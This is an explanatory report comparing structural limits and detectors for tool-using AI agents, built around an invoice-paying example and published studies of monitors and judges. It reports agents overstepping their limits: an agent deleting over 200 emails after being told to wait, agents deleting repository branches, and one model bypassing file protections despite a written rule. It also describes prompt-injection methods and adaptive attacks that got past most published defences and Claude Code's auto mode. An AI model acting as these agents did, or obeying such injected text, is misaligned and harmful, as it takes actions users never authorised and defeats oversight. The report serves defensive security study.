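# Structural versus detection-based defences for AI agents with real-world side effects

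## Agents that act, and two ways to protect them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as an email account, a web browser, a payment service or a file system. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, from Schneier on Security, uses the AI developer Anthropic's definition, "models using tools in a loop". Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which takes in text and returns text, an agent can also cause side effects, meaning changes outside its own conversation. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) uses this difference to distinguish the two kinds of system. Agents also tend to run with little supervision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partner agencies in four other countries, describes systems that pursue loosely specified goals and make long-term plans without continuous human intervention.

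Engineers protect such systems in two broad ways. A structural defence uses something outside the model to limit what the agent can do or what outside text can influence, which makes some actions impossible. A detection-based defence judges whether an input, an action or a series of actions looks harmful. It leaves harmful actions possible and tries to catch them, so it has an error rate.

### How a tool call becomes a side effect

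The model only produces text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; LLM stands for large language model) divides the agent's loop into six steps, two of them optional. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents, and it may reason in writing about what to do next. The model then generates a tool call, a short piece of structured text that gives a tool's name and values for its parameters. Software around the model carries out the call. The result is added to the model's context, the running text that the model extends, and the loop begins again.

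An assistant might read a user's email, pay invoices and save notes for later sessions. When the user asks it to pay this week's bills, the model generates a call to the email tool, which returns the text of three invoices. For each invoice, the model generates a call to the payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount. Nothing outside the conversation changes until the payment software accepts a call and money leaves the account. The assistant may then save a note about a supplier's bank details and load it next month as background. One of the three invoices could, however, contain hidden instructions to change the payee.

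If a chatbot gives a user the wrong account number, the user can still catch the mistake before paying. When an agent makes the payment itself, the money moves before anyone reads about it, and getting it back takes time and other people's help. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot's harmful answer as a failure of content and an agent's harmful action as a failure of authorisation. A fraudulent payment call is worded like any other payment call, but nobody with the right to choose the payee chose this one.

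### Why the model follows the invoice

The hidden text in the invoice is a prompt injection, which is text from an outside party that makes a model follow that party's instructions instead of the user's. It arrives in untrusted data, meaning anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its operator wrote or vouched for. Microsoft (2025) explains the mechanism with the simple example of a web page that a user wants summarised. The application joins the page's text to the user's instruction and passes the combined text to the model. Invoices, shared documents and tool outputs reach the model in the same way.

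Conventional programs have separate channels for different kinds of input, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent keeps everything in one context. Developers mark the parts of that context with role tags, which label each passage as the system's, the user's or a tool's, but the model still processes the whole as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer the source of a passage more from how it sounds than from its label, so a model can give a line in an invoice the same authority as a user's request if it reads like one.

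The assistant needs the invoice for the amount and the due date, so it can't disregard it altogether. As Microsoft notes, the whole reason for putting any text into a model's input is to influence the output. The user wants the invoice to influence some parts of the payment but not others, and nothing in the single stream of text enforces that division.

### Harm with no attacker present

Agents also cause damage when nothing they read is malicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature in the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and pursue the user's goal by means the user would not approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in its input, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may pursue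 a goal of its own, which Anthropic was not seeing in practice at the time. Only prompt injection requires an attacker. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted to alter the structure of a live database.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Yue's account, reproduced by Simon Willison (2026), adds that Yue tried and failed to stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer. The request to wait was text in the agent's context, like the emails themselves,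 and no software outside the model blocked the deletions.

How often agents overstep depends a good deal on how researchers test them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless requests to four coding agents in 500 scenarios, for about 7,500 runs. Three products that acted without asking overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the model. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before it continues and overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. In the 10,000 runs behind *SNARE* (2026), 19.51% of harmless tasks led to unauthorised actions, but the researchers designed those scenarios to elicit this behaviour, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use.

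The newest evidence is from November 2026. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had another model continue it towards a tempting situation. Across 900 continuations, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a ten-point scale of overreach, and about seven in ten runs received the lowest mark. But the specific overstep that each situation invited occurred in anywhere from 1% to 94% of runs. One situation consisted only of questions, which the agents sometimes treated as orders, as the invoice assistant would if its user asked which bills were overdue and it paid them. Kimi K3 also kept bypassing file protections after a written rule forbade it, while the other two models stopped.

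A detector that searches incoming text for planted instructions will find nothing in any of these cases, though one that examines the agent's actions may still catch them. A spending cap applies whatever the cause. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* likewise argues that passwords and keys that never enter the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whether an attacker, a careless user or the model itself is at fault.

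### Limits, detectors and the cases in between

For the invoice assistant, a structural defence could be a policy gate, ordinary software that allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. The gate might hold an allowlist of accounts the user has confirmed and refuse payments to any others. A detection-based defence could be a classifier, a model that labels each invoice as harmless or suspicious before the agent reads it. It could also be a second model that compares each proposed payment with what the user asked for.

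Training a model to resist injections, or warning it about them in its system prompt, changes what the agent tends to do. These measures are neither structural nor detection-based, because they add no outside limit and no separate check whose verdict could be right or wrong.

The terms "deterministic" and "probabilistic" do not mark the division between structural limits and detectors, though writers on agent security often use them as if they did. Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely without stopping every instance, and deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail. It uses both terms within prevention, detection and damage limitation, so neither term is specific to limits or to detectors. "Deterministic" can also describe a program that gives the same result every time, and such a program may still guarantee very little.

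| | Same input, same result | Result can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Payment software refuses every account missing from the user's list | Payment software enforces a list that a model compiles for each task |
| Detection-based | A filter flags invoices that contain certain phrases | A model judges whether an invoice contains instructions |

The phrase filter is deterministic detection, so it always returns the same verdict on the same invoice. An attacker who rewords the instruction gets past it every time. A list that a model compiles has a different weakness. Progent, a research system, checks each tool call against its rules with ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules and can widen them in response to what tools return. An invoice could therefore influence the limit meant to contain it. Narisetty and colleagues tested a hand-written attack on this rule-writing component,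 using a small open model as the agent. The attack did no better than a standard one, but they caution that it may have been weak.

Approval prompts, which ask the user to allow or refuse an action before it happens, are partly structural and partly detection-based. Software outside the model holds the payment until the user approves it, which is a structural defence. But the user still has to detect whether something is wrong with the payment, and people make more mistakes as they tire of being asked. Microsoft relies on consent where it can neither detect nor limit a harm well enough. Its Outlook assistant, for example, drafts messages that the user has to send. In the invoice case, much depends on what the prompt displays. A user who sees a familiar supplier's name above an unfamiliar account number may well approve the payment.

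### What the history of SQL injection supports

The case for structural defences draws on older software. A website that looks up customers by name might build its database query by joining fixed SQL, the language of database queries, to whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then rewrite the query and read or alter the database. Narisetty and colleagues argue that parameterised queries cured this problem, rather than better recognition of malicious queries. The programmer fixes the structure of the query first, and the database then treats the visitor's text as a value, whatever it contains. They find the same pattern in the cures for buffer overflows, where data spills into the part of memory that controls a program, and for cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a stranger's text as code.

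The UK's National Cyber Security Centre objected to the comparison in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, its technical director for platforms research, points out that parameterised queries work because a database engine already handles instructions and data differently. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, without that built-in separation. Training a model to rank instructions above data, marking the data and scanning for attacks all add a distinction on top of a technology that lacks one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

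Narisetty and colleagues accept that point. They write that natural language has no grammar separating commands from content, so the separation has to happen outside the model. The history is therefore weaker support than the slogan suggests, because structure succeeded where a parser could tell code from data, and no parser can do that inside a model. Separation is easier at the edge of the system. A payment call has separate fields for the payee and the amount, and ordinary software can check both without interpreting the invoice's text.

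David C reaches the same practical conclusion by another route. A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with less privilege tricks into acting on their behalf. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can approve payments through the agent, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the payments. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and argues that if designers cannot rule out the confusion, they should plan for it. At worst, an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Filters make that outcome less likely, but only limiting what the agent can do reduces the potential damage. David C therefore wants designers to concentrate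 on safeguards outside the model that constrain actions, and suggests that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

David C finds attractive a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose text it processes. A stranger who emails an invoice has no right to move the user's money, so an assistant that has read the invoice should have none either. The rule would stop the assistant from paying fraudulent invoices, but applied strictly, it would stop it from paying any invoice it had read. David C does not dismiss detection, since attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack, and a log of failed tool calls can expose them early.

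### Measuring errors

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 invoices in a year, 20 of them with hidden instructions, and a detector screens them all. The detector's miss rate is the share of harmful invoices it lets through, so if it misses two of the 20, the rate is 10%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless invoices it flags, so if it flags 100 of the 9,980, the rate is about 1%. Because the two rates have different denominators, a low false-alarm rate can still mean that most alarms are false when attacks are rare. Here, 100 of the year's 118 alarms are for harmless invoices.

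Anthropic's published test figures for the classifier behind its coding agent's auto mode show a trade-off between false alarms and misses. The classifier, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had two stages. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real overeager ones. A slower second stage, which reconsidered only the actions the first had flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 real actions, but the miss rates come from only 52 overeager ones. Nine misses in 52 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30% for the true miss rate.

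Attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so it measures the whole system rather than one detector. Of the two invoices the detector missed, the model might ignore the instructions in one and the payment software might refuse the unlisted account in the other. The detector's miss rate would still be 10%, but the attack success rate would be zero. The rate means little without the number of attempts. Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single try and 5% to 6% of the time after 100 tries that adapted to the model's defences. A policy gate whose code works refuses every unlisted account, so it has no miss rate for that rule, but it can still let through an inflated bill from a listed supplier or turn away an honest new supplier.

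## How detectors work and what they miss

A probabilistic defence can act at four points between a supplier's emailed invoice and a payment. Developers can train the model to ignore instructions hidden in the invoice. A classifier can screen the invoice before the model reads it. A judge, usually a second model, can examine each payment the agent proposes, and a monitor can examine the whole series of actions. Only the last three are detectors, but all four lower the chance of harm without ruling it out.

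### Training the model to ignore instructions

Developers collect or generate examples of injected instructions and train the model to keep to the user's task when it encounters them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, among other defences. The trained model still receives the same mixed text and returns its next action without a score or warning, so if it follows an injection, nothing in the output marks the failure.

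This training relies on a difference between the user's instructions and everyone else's, so an attacker can get around it by having the user enter the malicious instructions. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic believes a classifier would have done no better, because there is nothing anomalous to detect when the user types the instruction.

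A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of web-page injections observed in the wild, tested sixteen models as detectors and fifteen of them as agents. Some agents followed the same injections they had identified as detectors.

### Classifying text before the model reads it

A text classifier takes a piece of untrusted data, such as an invoice, and scores how likely it is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, ordinary software blocks the text, removes it or attaches a warning. Most classifiers are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless text and known attacks.

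Injection detectors usually don't receive the user's request. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) re-tested the most downloaded detectors along with newer ones built for agents, and only one could take the request as an input, a use its documentation does not describe. Without the request, a detector has little basis for judging a line such as "please use our new bank details", which is routine if the user asked for supplier records to be updated and suspicious if the user asked only for a summary. The detectors also accept just 512 to 2,048 tokens at a time, so software has to split a long document and score each piece separately. Two further detectors flagged every harmless passage of software documentation, and the researchers left them out.

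False alarms are a problem for better detectors too. In the *BrowseSafe++* tests, the best general model working from a prompt wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. At that rate, the invoice assistant would delay about 1,400 of its 10,000 invoices a year. A much smaller model trained for the job wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4%, compared with 19% to 21% for GPT-5.5.

Some newer detectors read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, instead of the text itself. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao et al., 2026) starts from about 30 pairs of requests, one inside the agent's assigned purpose and one outside it. At each layer, it averages the difference between the activations for the two kinds of request, which gives a direction *v* associated with breaking the agent's rules. A new input with activation *h* receives the score *h·v*/‖*v*‖, which measures how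 far *h* points in that direction. The detector combines the scores from the most informative layers and raises an alarm if the combined score exceeds a threshold.

The detector missed fewer than 1% of the attacks in its developers' tests. But those attacks push an agent outside its purpose, for example by getting a recipe assistant to discuss recycling. Sending a payment to the wrong account still falls within the invoice assistant's purpose, so the detector may have no such conflict to measure.

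### Judging each proposed action

An action judge works later, after the model has generated a tool call and before any software carries it out. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as *y* = *f*(*a*, *H*, *u*, *T*), where *a* is the proposed action, *H* the history of earlier actions and their results, *u* the user's request and *T* the descriptions of the available tools. The output *y* labels the action safe, controversial or unsafe. For the invoice assistant, *a* would be a payment call and *H* would include the text of the invoices.

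Existing models varied widely at this task. Mou and colleagues tested them on 1,220 steps, 352 of them unsafe, from AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with prompt injections added. GPT-4o, now an old model, caught all 352 unsafe steps, but its overall accuracy implies that it also flagged about 62% of the harmless ones. Qwen3Guard, a model built to moderate chat, caught only six. The researchers also trained their own judge on similar steps, and it caught 89% of the unsafe steps while flagging about 7% of the harmless ones.

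Detectors can score much higher on easier tests. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a check that compares each tool call, and the data it returns, with the user's goal. The check gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that they don't match. On 1,000 synthetic cases, its default model caught 98.6% of the bad ones at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The bad cases involve actions unrelated to the request, such as opening bank records when the user wanted to schedule a meeting. By design, the check does not flag related actions that help achieve the goal. Paying an invoice is closely related to "pay this week's bills" even if the account belongs to a fraudster, so the score is weak evidence that the check catches the fraud that matters most here.

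The judge receives the action but cannot directly determine what caused it. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a different kind of defence, makes this point about agents in general. By the time a permitted action reaches review, the agent has already absorbed any information it should have ignored, and no record shows which parts of its context influenced the action.

### Judging the whole series of actions

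Suppose the assistant reads the supplier list, saves it to a file, shares the folder and then emails a link to a stranger. Each step on its own could be part of ordinary bookkeeping. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) makes the general point that safety can depend on how requests, tool outputs and actions relate across an interaction. A trajectory monitor therefore reads the whole record of a run, called a trajectory or trace, and returns a verdict on it. Some monitors, such as AgentDoG, also diagnose what went wrong.

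A detector that judges a run after it finishes may be too late to prevent the harm. The record can also look legitimate. Anthropic notes that after an injection steers an agent into sending data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of such monitoring, on 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guardrails. They took multistep runs that agents had completed correctly and edited one step in each to introduce one of 12 kinds of risk, ranging from injections and leaked passwords to invented tools and outdated interfaces. They then cut each run off at the edited step and had each detector assess what remained, to test whether it could intervene partway through.

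When Chen and colleagues asked detectors only whether a run was safe, none did much better than guessing. Their main measure averages the share of harmful runs and the share of harmless runs that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The best score was 59%, or 63% when the prompt defined the risks. General models tended to flag most runs, harmful or not. GPT-5 mini flagged 86% of harmful runs and 83% of harmless ones. Specialised guardrails mostly flagged too few runs. One based on Llama 3 flagged 19% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones.

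Changing the question made a large difference for some models. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to choose between "benign" and four named types of risk, its score rose from 48% to 84%, the best result in the study. GPT-5 mini stayed at 52%. A detector's error rates therefore depend on both the model and its instructions, and an operator who rewrites the prompt needs to measure them again.

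Models' scores correlated strongly (about 0.8) with skill at reading structured data and hardly at all (0.05) with resistance to jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers). Chen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is parsing dense records of tool calls, but the correlation only suggests this explanation because so few models were tested. The detectors were more accurate on runs of 15 or more steps than on runs of five.

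The overall averages mix security failures with ordinary defects, such as a missing label for a data type, so they understate how well the detectors handle attacks. The best models caught nearly all the injections in tool outputs. But the researchers chose these injections in advance, and no attacker adjusted them to get past the detector.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, tested 12 published defences against that missing attacker. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Three relied on prompts that emphasise the user's task or forbid bad behaviour, three relied on training, and four were classifiers that filter text. The last two relied on a hidden test. Data Sentinel, for example, prompts a model to repeat a secret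 word while it processes the suspect text, and flags the text if the model fails.

The researchers attacked each defence with software that tried a text, observed the response and revised the text. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The table gives their results for the seven defences they tested on AgentDojo with interchangeable models. The automated attacker could make up to 800 attempts per scenario, but typically needed fewer than 50 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

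| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeded, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
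| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign went from 2% success on the fixed benchmark to 96%. StruQ and Circuit Breakers, both training methods, failed in every case tested, and RPO, an optimised prompt, failed in 96% to 98%. Data Sentinel's developers had reported almost no misses, but the attack got past it every time. Human competitors beat every challenge they were set. People and software both attempted 29 scenarios. The software succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each.

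A fixed test set overstates protection partly because developers often test a defence on the same known attacks they built it around. More fundamentally, the test measures the share of listed attacks that get through, whereas an attacker needs only one text that works and can keep looking for it. If a filter stops 99 of 100 listed attacks, an attacker who discovers the hundredth will use it. The listed attacks may also be too weak to test a defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted every fixed attack with no added defence, so any filter placed in front of it would have scored perfectly, yet the adaptive attacker succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

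These results are limited because the models are now old and the automated attacker received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider may not have. The filters did stop some attacks. PIGuard did so most clearly, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it in place. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted data, because the design of those defences would have made the attacks fail in most of the study's scenarios. Their findings are therefore evidence against defences based on prompts, training or detectors, but not against that structural approach.

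The gap between fixed and adaptive tests persists with newer models. In October 2026, *BrowseSafe++* reported an average attack success rate of 79% across the agents it tested, after an automated attacker repeatedly revised injections that had failed at first.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode is an action judge in everyday use. It replaces most approval prompts and has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. The agent can read files, search and edit inside the user's project without review, while the judge reviews commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A separate classifier scans tool outputs and adds a warning to the agent's context if the text looks like an injection.

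The judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool outputs so that injections in them cannot reach the judge. In Anthropic's tests, the judge missed more overeager actions when it received both. Removing the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the judge then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

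This protection withholds some evidence from the judge, so it cannot tell whether the agent looked up a value or made it up. A judge of the same design for the invoice assistant would receive the request to pay this week's bills and a call with an account number, but not the invoice, so it could not check the account number against the invoice.

The judge missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in Anthropic's first tests and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly inferred the user's consent. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The false-alarm rate was 0.4%, and these errors did less damage than they might have because a blocked agent receives the reason and can try another way. After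 three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user decides.

Auto mode did far worse on a harder test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside study of 128 scenarios that varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81% of 142 harmful actions and blocked 20% of harmless ones. Some of the harmful actions never reached the judge, because auto mode exempts certain tools and edits, but the miss rate was still 70% among those that did. A second model did most of the labelling, with some human checking, and when a request is vague it is often unclear whether an action oversteps or shows reasonable initiative. Even so, the gap between 17% and 81% shows how much a miss rate depends on which cases the testers choose.

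Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports better results from a later study, in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their approval prompts. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate stayed flat. Because the danger was so clear, this was an easier test of consent than the 52 real cases.

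Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the success rate against those models averaged only 0.09% without auto mode, so nearly all the resistance came from the models themselves. The attacks had also been tuned against the older Opus 4.7, not against auto mode. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack that defeated auto mode about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

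### The case for detectors

Detectors do not need a complete list of allowed actions, which people under time pressure write too loosely. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created rules allowing shell commands without a permission prompt, and many of those rules permitted almost anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules and evaluates each command by its likely effect. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, auto mode checks what the script does.

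Detectors can also use meaning and context that are hard to put into a rule. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because it went beyond the request, although the same role might have been right for a different request. In the invoice case, a policy gate would allow payment to a listed supplier for work that the user had cancelled in an earlier message, while a judge that received the message could flag the payment.

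Even an imperfect detector can remove much of the risk when the underlying model is easier to fool. In the Trajectory Labs tests, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer, and 5.83% when OpenAI's action judge reviewed its work. Despite their results, Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

Detectors have also improved quickly, including on attacks their developers had not studied. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking auto mode and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had not shared. The judge caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.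 Across both sets of attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

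## How errors add up over steps and attempts

Apollo Research measured a miss rate of 7% per attack for Claude Code's judge after Anthropic improved it. If misses were independent, ten attacks would have about an even chance of getting at least one harmful action past the judge. Agents take many actions in a task, attackers can keep trying, and thousands of people may use the same product, so a rate for a single case means little without the number of cases.

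### The chance of at least one harmful action

Suppose that each step of a task has a chance *q* of containing an attack, and that a detector misses attacks at a rate *b*. A harmful action needs both an attack and a miss, so its chance at any one step is *qb*, and the chance of getting through that step safely is 1 − *qb*. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all *n* of them safely is (1 − *qb*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one harmful action is the remainder:

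P = 1 − (1 − *qb*)ⁿ

When every step contains an attack, *q* is 1. A detector with a 1% miss rate then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of letting at least one attack through in 100 steps.

| Attacked steps | 1% miss rate | 0.1% miss rate | 0.01% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

A detector that misses a tenth as much therefore lasts about ten times as many steps before it reaches the same risk.

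Attackers rarely reach every step. The invoice assistant received 10,000 invoices in a year, 20 of them malicious, so *q* is 0.2%. With a miss rate of 10%, *qb* is 0.02%. A week's batch of 200 invoices has about a 4% chance of leading to a fraudulent payment, and the chance over the whole year is 86%.

The formula treats every missed attack as a harmful action. If something else may still stop a missed attack, *b* should be the attack success rate instead. The formula also assumes that *b* stays constant and that the steps are independent, but published results contradict both assumptions.

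### Steps, attempts and users

The *n* in the formula can count steps in a task, attempts by an attacker or users exposed to an attack. An agent encounters more untrusted data in a longer task, but most of that data is harmless, so *q* is small. An attacker who tries repeatedly chooses when to attack, so *q* is 1 for each attempt, and *n* depends on the attacker's patience and on how soon anyone notices the failed attempts.

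When each user counts as an attempt, an attacker can reach a large *n* with little effort. Anthropic notes in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, its published report on testing the model, that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. Suppose such an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. The expected number of victims is then one, whether or not the outcomes are independent, but independence affects how the harm is distributed. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one victim. If the email works on every copy of the agent or on none, there is a 0.1% chance of a thousand victims and otherwise there are none. Users of one product share a model and often a system prompt, but their mail and requests differ, so the real distribution is probably between these extremes.

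### False alarms and rare attacks

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a detector flags harmless actions at a rate *f*, the chance of at least one false alarm in *m* harmless actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. At 0.4%, the rate Anthropic published for auto mode, that chance is 55% over 200 harmless actions and 98% over 1,000. Many of auto mode's false alarms never reach the user, but an assistant that asked the user about every alarm would interrupt more than half of its sessions of 200 harmless actions.

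The year's invoices produced mostly false alarms because attacks were rare. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*q*(1 − *b*) / [*q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*f*]

If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a 1% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate will raise an average of 0.99 real alarms and 40 false ones per 10,000 inputs, so only about 2.4% of its alarms will be real. Catching every attack would barely change that share, because the false alarms come from the 9,999 harmless inputs. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share of real alarms to about half. If attacks were more common, at one input in 100, the original detector's share would be 71%. An operator therefore has to estimate how often attacks occur, as well as the detector's two error rates, to judge how likely an alarm is to be real.

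The trade-off between misses and false alarms is harder to manage when both add up. A detector needs a miss rate of about 0.01% to keep the chance of any miss below 1% over 100 attacked steps. It also needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.005%, one eightieth of auto mode's, to keep the chance of any interruption below 1% over 200 harmless actions.

### Testing independence on published figures

Developers now publish attack success rates for several numbers of attempts, so readers can test the assumption that attempts are independent. If they were, the rate for one attempt would determine the rate for any larger number.

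The oldest series here is for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model that Anthropic has since replaced. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%. The estimate is fairly close at ten attempts but far too high at a hundred, when the attacks had still failed in more than a third of cases.

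Later figures come from a different Gray Swan benchmark, built from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the first competition, a collaboration with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The card for Fable 5.1 uses a newer set with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

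| Model and attack set | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July set | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, July set | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer set | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, newer set | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newer set | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Every observed figure is below its prediction, but the evidence is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the Claude models. Fable 5.1's gap comes from rounding. Its 0.1% rate is five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and from that figure the prediction under independence is 1.0%, which is what Gray Swan observed. Five successes are also too few to reveal a pattern. The two rows for Opus 5 show how much a rate depends on the test. The newer test of the same model used new attacks and sent some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, when a separate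 safety filter intervened.

The newest figures cover later models, but they cannot be used to test whether attempts are independent because they give the success rate for only one number of attempts. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

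*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own robustness score for GPT-6 Sol from October, in which 2.87% of attacks succeeded. The score comes without the number of attempts it covers. If it covers single attempts and these are independent, an attacker would have a 35% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, though GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest that the real figure could be about half that. If it already covers many attempts, GPT-6 Sol is much stronger than its predecessor.

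### Why repeated attempts resemble one another

An attack that fails once often fails again for the same reason. The model may be well trained for that kind of task, or the task may leave few ways for injected text to change what the model does. Many attacks succeed on other tasks, and the average success rate combines both kinds of task.

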